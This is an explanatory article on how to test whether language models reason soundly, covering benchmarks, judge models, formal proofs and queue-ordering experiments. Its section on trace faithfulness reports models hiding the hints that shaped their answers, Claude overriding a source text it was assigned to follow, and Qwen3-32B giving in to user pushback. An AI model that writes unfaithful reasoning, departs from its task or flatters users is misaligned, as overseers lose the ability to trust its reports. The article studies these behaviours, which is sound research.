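# Whether a language model has a general capacity for sound reasoning, and how to test for it

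## What is a capacity for sound reasoning, and how does it differ from a justified answer?

A capacity for sound reasoning is a stable ability to draw the conclusions that premises or evidence support, across a range of cases, including untested ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many questions that people answer by reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether the models have this ability or arrive at right answers in some other way. The disagreement is hard to settle because observers see only particular answers, often with an argument attached, while the ability concerns all the answers a model would give. A model might argue one case flawlessly and fail on a slightly altered one, or reason well in nearly every case and make a mistake in the one being examined.

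### How a language model answers, and how researchers score it

A language model is an artificial neural network, which processes an input layer by layer using a large set of adjustable numerical weights. During training, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve these predictions (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To generate text, the program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. It usually picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same question can therefore get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next.

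A program trained to predict tokens may still be able to reason. People who conclude from its training that it cannot are committing what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because they mistake the training objective for a complete description of what the system does. Developers train the most advanced models to write a reasoning trace, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. Traces improve results and let a model solve multi-step problems that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. But they are weaker evidence of reasoning than they look, since experiments have found that a trace's logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

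Models are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and scored by accuracy, the percentage of right answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so the score also depends on how repeated tries are counted. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a question if at least one of k tries succeeds; under pass^k, all k must succeed. With four independent tries, a model that is right 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of credit under pass@k (1 − 0.1⁴) but only about a 66% chance under pass^k (0.9⁴). Pass@k is useful for learning whether a model can find the answer at all, while pass^k is better suited to someone who has to depend on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made of tasks that people find easy, applies pass^k across groups of four related prompts, so a model has to answer correctly despite changes in the prompt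 as well as repetition.

### Warranted steps

An inference is a step from premises or evidence to a conclusion, and it is warranted when they support that conclusion. Sometimes the support is complete. An argument is deductively valid, in the definition of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Suppose that Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Dan. Then Amy is in front of Dan, whoever the three are. (Strictly, the argument needs one more premise, which speakers leave unstated: that the people stand in a line. If they sat in a circle, the conclusion would not follow.)

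Other inferences only make their conclusions probable. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* describes inductive arguments as ones whose premises are meant to give some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A juror who knows that the accused had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon has excellent grounds for believing him guilty, but could still be wrong.

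Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. A capacity for sound reasoning involves a broader sense of the word, in which reasoning is sound when its steps are warranted. Suppose a user tells a model that Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Dan, but Bob is really behind Dan. If the model concludes that Amy is in front of Dan, it has reasoned well, even though its argument is not sound in the logician's sense because one premise is false.

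The reasoning discussed so far concerns what to believe, and philosophers call it theoretical. Practical reasoning concerns what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, reasons for belief are typically evidence that makes a claim more likely, while reasons for action count for or against doing something. If someone wants to speak to Amy, working out that she is at the front of the queue is theoretical reasoning, and deciding on that basis to walk to the front is practical reasoning. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds, as when a person judges that they ought to get back to work but reads a mystery novel for another hour. A model's correct advice about the best option is therefore not yet evidence about what it would choose.

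### Four routes to the same "yes"

A language model might be told that Amy is in front of Bob in a queue and Bob is in front of Dan, then asked whether Amy is in front of Dan. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses questions of this kind. The right answer is "yes". A model could reach it by inference, joining the two premises through Bob, but it could also reach it in at least three ways without joining them.

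One is recall, because training text covers much of the internet and may include a test question together with its answer, an overlap that researchers call contamination. The essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, written in the days of GPT-4, cites a report by Horace He, an undergraduate researcher, that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before the end of its training data and none of ten that appeared later. Models have since become much better at programming, but a score on old problems is still just as hard to interpret. Recall cannot explain everything, though. Millière and Buckner point out that models demonstrably produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity for memorisation is limited.

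Another is a shortcut, a surface feature that happens to correlate with the right answers. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions an image classifier that identified malignant skin cancers partly by the ruler in the photograph. For the queue, a word-matching rule would work: answer "yes" if the person in question comes just before the words "in front of" in some premise. Amy does, so the rule gives the right answer. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their own questions allow a shortcut, since they always concern the two ends of the line, and a single premise about an end person is enough to tell which end it is. The word-matching rule fails on a different question. Suppose the queue runs Amy, Bob, Dan, Eve, and the question is whether Dan is in front of Bob. One premise reads "Dan is in front of Eve", so the rule yields "yes", but the right answer is "no".

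A model can also answer correctly by luck. Guessing on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, and a model that favors one answer appears to succeed wherever that answer is correct. When Jiang and Zhai rephrased their queues in terms of left and right, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the questions in their original presentation, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

On all four routes, the answer is true and the premises the model was given support it. The routes differ in whether the answer is based on that support. Epistemologists call this link the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as holding between a belief and a reason when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. For example, a juror may have heard all the evidence of guilt but convict because the accused looks suspicious.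 Although she has good reasons for her belief, it is unjustified because she does not hold it for those reasons.

Turri argues in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* that a belief can rest on good premises and still be unjustified. In one of his cases, Ponens and Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these premises alone, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses the ordinary rule that "if p then q" and "p" together imply "q". Lacy uses a rule that allows any conclusion to be drawn from any two premises. Only Ponens is justified, because justification depends on how a person uses reasons as well as on the reasons themselves. A model that reads both premises about the queue but reaches its answer by matching words is in Lacy's position.

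Whether a language model has beliefs, and so reasons for holding them, is controversial, but a causal account of basing makes the matter easier to test. On Kevin McCain's account, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason directly causes it, so changing the reason would change the belief, other causes aside. An experimenter can test this with the queue by reversing the second premise, so that Dan is in front of Bob. Amy and Dan are then both in front of Bob, and the premises don't settle which of them is further forward. A model that still answers "yes" in repeated runs was not relying on the content of the second premise.

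The Rebus Community's *Epistemic Justification* observes that a person can also be justified in believing something false, since a realistic hallucination of a tree could be indistinguishable from the sight of one. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia but still seem justified in believing it. A model that reproduces an answer from a trustworthy source may likewise have decent grounds for it without having reasoned.

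None of this amounts to a capacity. A model may genuinely infer that Amy is in front of Dan but fail to work out the order in a queue of twenty. Logicians similarly distinguish a single derivation from the rules behind it. They call a calculus sound only if every theorem its rules can produce is valid, and no single correct proof establishes that. Philosophers separately dispute how far the justification of one answer depends on the general reliability of the method behind it, and reliabilists hold that it does depend on this.

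### Competence and performance

The distinction between an ability and its display on a given occasion comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered, which cover indefinitely many sentences the speaker has never met. Chomsky added that speakers can be wrong about their own competence, so asking them is not a reliable way to determine it. The same caution applies to a model's description of how it reasons.

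Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin does not know the language. An observer sees a failure in both cases. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, conclude that one success does not establish a capacity in a language model, and that one failure does not disprove it, because the failure may come from the prompt's format or a limit on the output. Philosophers disagree about when repeated failure shows that a capacity is absent.

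For Chomsky, competence was a mental reality underlying behaviour, but Jiang and Zhai adapt the idea to reasoning as a condition on behaviour. The model must be right across a problem family, which is a set of problems that the same rule solves, including larger ones and equivalent wordings. A finite experiment can show that a model violates this condition, but not that the condition holds throughout the family. Jiang and Zhai also give up any direct claim about the process inside the model, which might meet the condition on every tested problem by using a shortcut that nobody has thought to rule out.

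Some philosophers would object to using the word "reasoning" for language models at all. On demanding accounts, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, and a system without beliefs cannot do that. Millière and Buckner also describe functional accounts, which focus on how a system gets from one state to the next. For example, continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on that particular content, whereas the rule that Ponens used works the same way whatever its premises are about. Functional accounts are more useful for testing because experiments can help determine whether a system meets them.

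### What "general" can mean

*Can Large Language Models Reason?* notes that a person who can add can solve any addition problem, not only 23 + 37. In the queue example, generality could mean that a model copes with new wordings ("Bob is behind Amy"), with longer queues, or with other subjects, such as who is richer than whom. It could also mean that the model is good at quite different kinds of reasoning, such as finding the best explanation of some evidence, drawing an analogy, or choosing a plan.

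Success in one of these respects doesn't guarantee success in another. On Jiang and Zhai's questions about queues of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% correctly in the original front-and-behind wording, but 70.9% when the same hidden orders were described in terms of left and right. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same change, so which model scored higher depended on the wording. GPT-4.1's mean accuracy across two front-and-behind wordings fell as queues grew, from 98.3% with four people to 73.1% with 1,024. A longer list is also harder to search, so this drop does not by itself show a limit on inference. The newer GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, scored 99.9% on the original wording over the same range of sizes.

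Subject matter can interfere with reasoning even when the logical form stays the same. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models, like people, judged arguments more accurately when the believable conclusion was also the valid one. A perfect record on problems about queues would not show that a model can weigh conflicting testimony or choose sensibly under risk. Jiang and Zhai warn against concluding that a model has general reasoning ability because it succeeds on one family of generated problems, or that it has no useful reasoning abilities because it fails on them.

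## What can be learned by checking answers and arguments one at a time?

Most evidence about how well language models reason comes from checking their outputs one at a time and counting the successes. Checkers can compare the final answer with an answer key. A reader or a second model can also examine each written step, and a computer can verify the whole argument if the model writes it as a formal proof. Stricter checks give better grounds for accepting a particular output, but they don't by themselves show how the model would handle the next problem.

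### The final answer

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. In one of them, A says that if C is a truth-teller then B is a liar, B says that A is a truth-teller exactly when C is a liar, and C says that A is a truth-teller. The only consistent solution is that A and C tell the truth and B lies. A program searched each response for the right solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this method cannot distinguish a right answer reached by valid steps from one reached by chance or faulty reasoning. A blind guess would be right one time in eight, since there are eight ways to label three people as truth-tellers or liars.

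A right answer also does not reliably predict whether a model will solve the same puzzle on its next attempt. The model Phi-4 solved between 45% and 49% of the puzzles with each of four prompts that recommended different strategies, but it solved 82.9% with at least one of the four. It therefore solved many puzzles with one prompt and failed them with another.

### The written steps

Checking an argument means checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether together they support the answer. This can reveal a false step in an argument for a correct answer, as an example from Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, shows. They asked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 whether two programs that process a row of pixels always produce the same result. Opus correctly answered that they do, and its numbered argument looks convincing and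 has roughly the right idea. But one step falsely claims that the variables x and y have equal values in both programs each time the main loop repeats. One program resets them to zero after finishing a pixel, while the other resets them when it starts the next one. In a run that Wang and colleagues reconstructed by hand, x and y were 0 and 0 in the first program at that point, but 5 and 0 in the second.

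Reading arguments this closely is slow, so researchers often use another model, called a judge, to do it. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answers from about 65,000 traces and had a judge pick the multiple-choice option that the remaining text supported. Across six models answering in English, the judge's option differed from the model's own answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases. In Korean the range was 8.5% to 13.3%, although translating the Korean traces into English for the judge may have caused some of the mismatches. The judge was also unreliable, choosing the same option as two human annotators only 62.5% of the time on 24 traces where the annotators agreed.

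*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (ICLR 2026) used a judge model to assess understanding separately from correctness on ConceptARC. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows how some grids of coloured cells change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy, averaging over 90% on 11 of the benchmark's 16 concepts and over 80% on the other five in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). In the ICLR study, a solver model attempted 160 puzzles three times each. The judge read only the reasoning trace and scored whether it showed a grasp of the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the correctness of the answer did not match the judge's assessment of the reasoning.

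That percentage combines two faults. A model may state the right rule but slip in execution and fill in a cell wrongly, or it may get the right grid from a wrong rule, in which case it may fail on the next puzzle with the same concept. The figure also includes the judge's own mistakes, which could account for a lot of it. Suppose the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and is wrong at the same rate e whether or not there is a mismatch. If the true share of mismatches is m, the observed share is m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e. An observed 38% then implies a true share of 35% if the judge errs one time in ten, 30% if it errs one time in five, and zero if it errs 38% of the time. The judge in Ovalle and colleagues' small comparison disagreed with people 37.5% of the time, though on a different task. Errors that favour agreement would instead hide real mismatches. The 38% is therefore hard to interpret without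 knowing how accurate the judge was. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) used people to judge the rules that models stated on the same benchmark, which is slower but safer.

Evidence that a model's answers don't always match its reasoning is firmer when a program can check the steps. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* tested models on problems up to ten levels deep that used logical operators under unfamiliar names. At depth seven, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in all of them the written reasoning was verifiably correct but the declared answer was wrong. Grading only the answers would count all 31 as failures to reason.

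Mathematical solutions with correct answers but faulty arguments are a good test of judges. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* describes a set of such solutions, each with at least one step that does not follow. A judge that solves the problem itself and only compares answers will pass them, because it does not evaluate the argument.

### Proofs that a program can check

Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a checking program. They gave five models 200 pairs of programs, 100 in each of two small invented languages, and asked first for a verdict with an ordinary argument and then, separately, for a formal proof. To write the proof, a model divides the two programs into fragments, states how their variables are related before and after each pair of fragments, and sets out how these claims combine. The checker tests the claims and the connections between them. The model may mark a claim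 as an assumption instead of proving it. A solver, a program that settles logical questions automatically, then tests whether the assumption is true.

The models gave the right verdict in 90.6% of cases, but the checker accepted only 56.4% of their first proofs. The verdicts deserve little weight because every pair in the benchmark was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. Giving the same answer every time would not have produced an acceptable proof. The table gives results for first attempts, and a proof can have more than one fault.

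| Model (200 tasks each) | Right verdicts | Accepted proofs | Malformed proofs | Proofs misapplying a rule | Proofs assuming a false claim | Proofs with a false connection | Share of program assumed in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 200 | 188 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 182 | 109 | 58 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 173 | 106 | 51 | 11 | 32 | 3 | 77.4% |
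| GPT-6 Luna | 157 | 81 | 44 | 77 | 31 | 29 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 194 | 80 | 76 | 25 | 16 | 3 | 94.1% |

Opus and GLM had almost the same number of accepted proofs but made different kinds of errors. Opus mostly broke the required format and seldom made a logical error. When it was given the checker's error reports and asked to correct its proofs, its acceptance rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5%, which suggests that its first score was a poor measure of its ability to construct the arguments. GLM also had trouble with the format, but it assumed something false in 32 proofs. Luna misapplied rules most often and had particular difficulty joining claims together. Of the 161 first responses in which all of Luna's assumptions were true, 23 had a faulty connection that a judge checking the claims one at a time would have missed. Usually, what Luna had claimed about one fragment did not supply what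 the next one needed.

Accepted proofs also differed in how much the model had worked out. Luna derived nothing in 38 of its 81 accepted proofs, and Qwen derived nothing in 50 of its 80. In these proofs, the model in effect wrote down what it had to prove as an assumption, and the solver confirmed it. Such proofs made Luna look better on harder tasks. Its acceptance rate rose from 28.6% on the simplest pairs to 50.0% on the most complex, where 20 of its 29 accepted proofs derived nothing. After feedback, Sol and Luna both had accepted proofs on 146 tasks, but assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. Both sets of proofs are good evidence that the programs are equivalent, within the limits of a solver that follows loops for only a bounded number of rounds, but most of the evidence in Luna's case comes from the solver.

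### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In a result that OpenAI made public on 26 October 2026, one of its models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". There are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs time at least 2^(cn). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new algorithm's exponent as roughly n log log n / √(log n). This exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the hypothesis is false.

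OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the rules of logic. This check is much stricter than a human reader's. For example, Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes an argument that relies on a quantity being less than one, which is false for very short inputs. A proof on paper can skip over those inputs, but a Lean proof must handle them separately.

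Lean cannot check whether the theorem it verifies is the one people care about. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone may translate a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a proof of something else. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the Lean version of this result with the intended one and found that it states the result correctly, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. A proof also establishes only what its theorem states. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, so the theorem does not give a faster way to solve practical problems.

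People could accept the proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, how many attempts it made or how often it is wrong. The proof would be just as good if a mathematician had written it. It is therefore fully justified, even though the model's capacity for reasoning has not been measured. Other researchers soon found simpler proofs, including two within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later.

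Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The training data could not have contained a published solution, and luck is not a serious explanation for a long, correct and original argument. The proof therefore shows that these models can sometimes construct difficult arguments, but a single proof cannot show how often they do so or on which kinds of problem they fail.

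### Why a good trace need not show how the answer was reached

Readers who treat a trace as evidence of a capacity for sound reasoning usually assume that the model got its answer from the steps it wrote. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. A trace can be unfaithful even if its logic is perfect, just as a juror might convict because the accused looks suspicious and then cite the fingerprints as the reason.

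The best-known tests of faithfulness insert a hint. An experimenter asks a question, asks it again with a suggested answer in the prompt, and looks for cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a trigonometry problem includes the remark that the answer is 4. Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, the trace contained some other justification. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate under 20% for reasoning models in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both date from early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

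*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a hint test examines one planted cue and one expected response. It might therefore exaggerate how often traces mislead in ordinary use, or miss other ways they mislead. Without planting cues, Arcuschin and colleagues found cases in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the accompanying arguments must be wrong, and a model that argues for "yes" both times is probably not relying on either argument.

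*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found another kind of separation in tasks where a model should stay faithful to a source text but may be inclined to override it. On such sources, 65.1% of Claude's traces contained an argument for overriding the source, for example that it was misinformation, and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's traces were classified as faithful. Claude's traces included a reason for departing from the source, unlike the silent traces in hint tests, but a reader who had not seen the original instruction could easily mistake them for responsible reasoning about the assigned task.

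*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied what happens when a user pushes back against a correct answer. On three sets of questions, when Qwen3-32B first gave in and changed its answer, 50% to 55% of its reasoning traces still reached the correct one. Someone who read only these traces would overestimate how often the model's final answers were correct. The margins of error are wide (39% to 62% on one set), and the study depends on a judge model, though this judge had the simpler task of reporting which option the trace reached.

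Another approach is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematics questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a trace to test whether the model's continuation follows them. If the model still gives the right answer after an error that should have made it wrong, the written steps did not determine the answer. Models also sometimes make an error in a trace without any intervention, then correct for it without mentioning it.

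Traces can still show how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. That makes sense for a calculation too long for the model to complete in a single pass through its network. A trace on an easy question deserves more suspicion, since the model may have computed its answer before writing the trace.

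*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association, across datasets and models, between whether an answer is right and whether the trace is faithful. One of its measures, which concerns the step to the final answer, did rise with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. A reader can still check an unfaithful trace as an argument and accept the answer if the argument is good. The model has then shown that it can write a good argument for that answer, which is useful but different from reaching answers by good reasoning.

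### When many checked outputs become evidence of a capacity

Repeated success can support a claim about a capacity if the cases fairly represent the range the claim covers. Suppose a tester draws 300 problems at random from a defined range and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on less than 1% of such problems. The calculation is valid only for random, independent draws and applies only to the range sampled, so testing GPT-4.1 on a thousand short queues would not have revealed its lower accuracy on long ones.

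Checking only a model's successes does not show how often it succeeds. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics, and says the model solved under 10% of the problems it received. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the total as about 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9%. Someone who checked only the published manuscripts could find every proof correct without learning that rate. The 9% estimates how the model does on open problems like the ones OpenAI chose. It does not measure mathematical ability in general, because mathematicians had been unable to solve these problems.

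Sol's verdicts in the program-equivalence study show that a perfect record can mislead even when nobody hides the failures. Sol judged all 200 pairs correctly, which would put its failure rate below about 1.5% if the pairs were independent random draws. But they were 100 pairs, each adapted to two languages, so the second hundred added less information than the first. More seriously, the correct verdict was "equivalent" for every pair, so a model with no understanding of programs could have matched the record by always giving that answer. Testing two thousand more pairs of the same kind would not have fixed this, but adding some programs that only look equivalent would have helped. Checking the proofs would also help, and Sol's record on those is impressive.

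Random sampling can also miss a rare kind of problem on which the model always fails. If such problems make up 1% of the range, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains three, the model will score 99% if it gets the rest right. A tester who suspects a weakness does better to choose 30 cases of that kind deliberately, or to compare matched variants of the same problem, but it is difficult to know which weaknesses to suspect.

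*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways. An examiner can choose a few questions that people with those misunderstandings would get wrong. The same exam is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. If its errors follow some other pattern, it can answer every question correctly and still interpret the concept in a way no human would.

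## Does the model draw the same inference whenever it is called for?

Some researchers use a test that depends less on knowing in advance how a model might go wrong. They choose a rule, such as the one for working out who is in front of whom in a queue, and have a program generate many problems that the rule solves. They vary the problems' size, wording or subject matter, and the model passes only if it answers every one correctly.

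A model that applies the rule should answer correctly despite all these changes, while one that matches words or recalls an answer should fail on some of them. The design can still mislead if a variation leaves a shortcut intact or adds a difficulty unrelated to the rule, such as a picture in which one object hides another.

### New numbers in old problems

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested models on familiar problems with new details. For one, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues at Consequent AI rewrote problems from MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark, as short computer programs. Each program generates new problems that need the same reasoning as the original. The Decoder's *Researchers identify a "reasoning gap" in large AI models* reports gaps of 58% to 80% between performance on the old and new problems. GPT-4 solved 541 of 5,000 new problems. Srivastava and colleagues suspected that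 the models had memorised many of the old answers. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and the two causes can't be separated from the scores alone.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues built the other benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, by making templates from a set of arithmetic word problems called GSM8K. Jiang and Zhai cite it as evidence that scores drop when a tester makes controlled changes to a problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, find this evidence less convincing, pointing out that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, handled the variants well.

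Nezhurina and colleagues used a simpler problem, in which changing the numbers should not affect the difficulty. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, with neither number above seven, and the model has to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4 was right about 48% of the time on average, but it was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 tries each. Even models that had failed this question did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

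The reasoning models of early 2025 had better averages but were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning traces scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues tried only four to six sets of numbers for each problem, so trouble with one set strongly affects a model's score. They acknowledge this lack of variety as a key limitation.

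Current models do much better on short text problems of this general kind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on groups of related text-only questions, even though a group earns full credit only if all 16 answers are right.

### Contamination and fresh problems

If a program generates the questions on the day of the test, the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. Jiang and Zhai's program, for example, draws names from a pool of about 2,500, which allows some 39 trillion different queues of four people.

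But a model can learn a question's template as well as the question itself. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly every numerical variant, and also a version in which Bob replaced Alice. It did far worse on a similar problem, not yet public, about both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples generated from the original template. Its accuracy on most variants of that template rose from almost zero to almost 100%, but it still did poorly on the problem with Alice and Bob. A leak could therefore explain Claude's results, although the experiment cannot show that one occurred.

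The generator can also produce problems that reveal their own answers. An early version of Jiang and Zhai's program began each problem with a list of names in the same order as the queue. After training on such problems, the model Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% on new queues of every size up to 2,048 people. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list, the model's accuracy dropped to 62% in one wording and 66% in another, about five points higher than without the training. Testing on new queues was therefore not enough to rule out this shortcut.

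Keeping questions secret is another defence. Google released 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the other 432 private. Models cannot train on the private questions while they remain secret, but outsiders also cannot check them for mistakes.

### Competence-based evaluation

Jiang and Zhai call their method competence-based evaluation. Their program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a hidden order. It writes a sentence about each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffles the sentences, and adds a yes-or-no question about the first and last people. The right answer follows from the hidden order, so nobody has to write an answer key.

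The program then makes a second presentation of the same queue. It turns some of the sentences round, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them again. The question and its answer stay the same. Let C₀ be 1 if the model answers the original presentation correctly and 0 if it does not, and let C₁, C₂ and so on do the same for the other presentations. The model meets the competence condition on a queue only if

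C₀ = C₁ = … = 1,

and it meets the condition for the family only if this holds for every queue in it.

With two presentations, each queue has one of three outcomes. The model may be right both times, wrong both times, or right exactly once. Jiang and Zhai call the proportions of these outcomes R, D and U, so

R + D + U = 1.

Mean accuracy is R + U/2, because a queue that the model gets right only one time out of two counts as half right. Invariance, the proportion of queues on which the model gives the same verdict both times, is R + D. Jiang and Zhai track these quantities as the queues grow and call the result a competence profile.

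GPT-4.1 was right in both presentations for 56.8% of queues of 1,024 people (R), right in only one for 32.7% (U) and wrong in both for the remaining 10.5% (D). Its mean accuracy was 56.8% plus half of 32.7%, or 73.1% after rounding. Seen alone, that figure could mislead a reader into thinking that GPT-4.1 could handle nearly three queues in four, because it includes queues where the model's success depended on which presentation it received.

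The two accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this. GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original presentations and 68.5% of the reworded ones. With those accuracies, R could be anywhere from 46%, if the errors overlapped as little as possible, to 68.5%, if they overlapped as much as possible. If success on one presentation were unrelated to success on the other, R would be about 53% (0.775 × 0.685), only slightly below the actual 56.8%. At this size, a right answer to one presentation was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 would get the same queue right in different words.

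Some of the disagreement arises because models choose their words partly at random. To estimate this, Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the original questions a second time. Across all sizes, it gave the same answer on 96.4% of the queues. Shuffling the sentences reduced agreement to 92.6%, and turning every sentence round while keeping their order reduced it to 80.2%. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from the change between "in front of" and "behind". The comparison is not exact, because a model may also vary more from run to run on the reworded questions, which Jiang and Zhai did not send twice.

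Invariance alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly invariant. Jiang and Zhai therefore also compare a model's invariance with the agreement that its preference for one answer would produce by itself. If the model answers "yes" with probability q, two unrelated answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% when q = 0.9.

### GPT-5.4 and the queues of 2,048

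OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lets users choose how much it reasons before answering. Jiang and Zhai tested four settings on the same questions, with 200 queues of each size. The last column of the table is calculated from the three before it, using the formulas for mean accuracy and invariance.

| Reasoning effort | Original wording, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 | Original wording, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 | Same verdict, 2,048 | Right both times, 2,048 |
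|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 47.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

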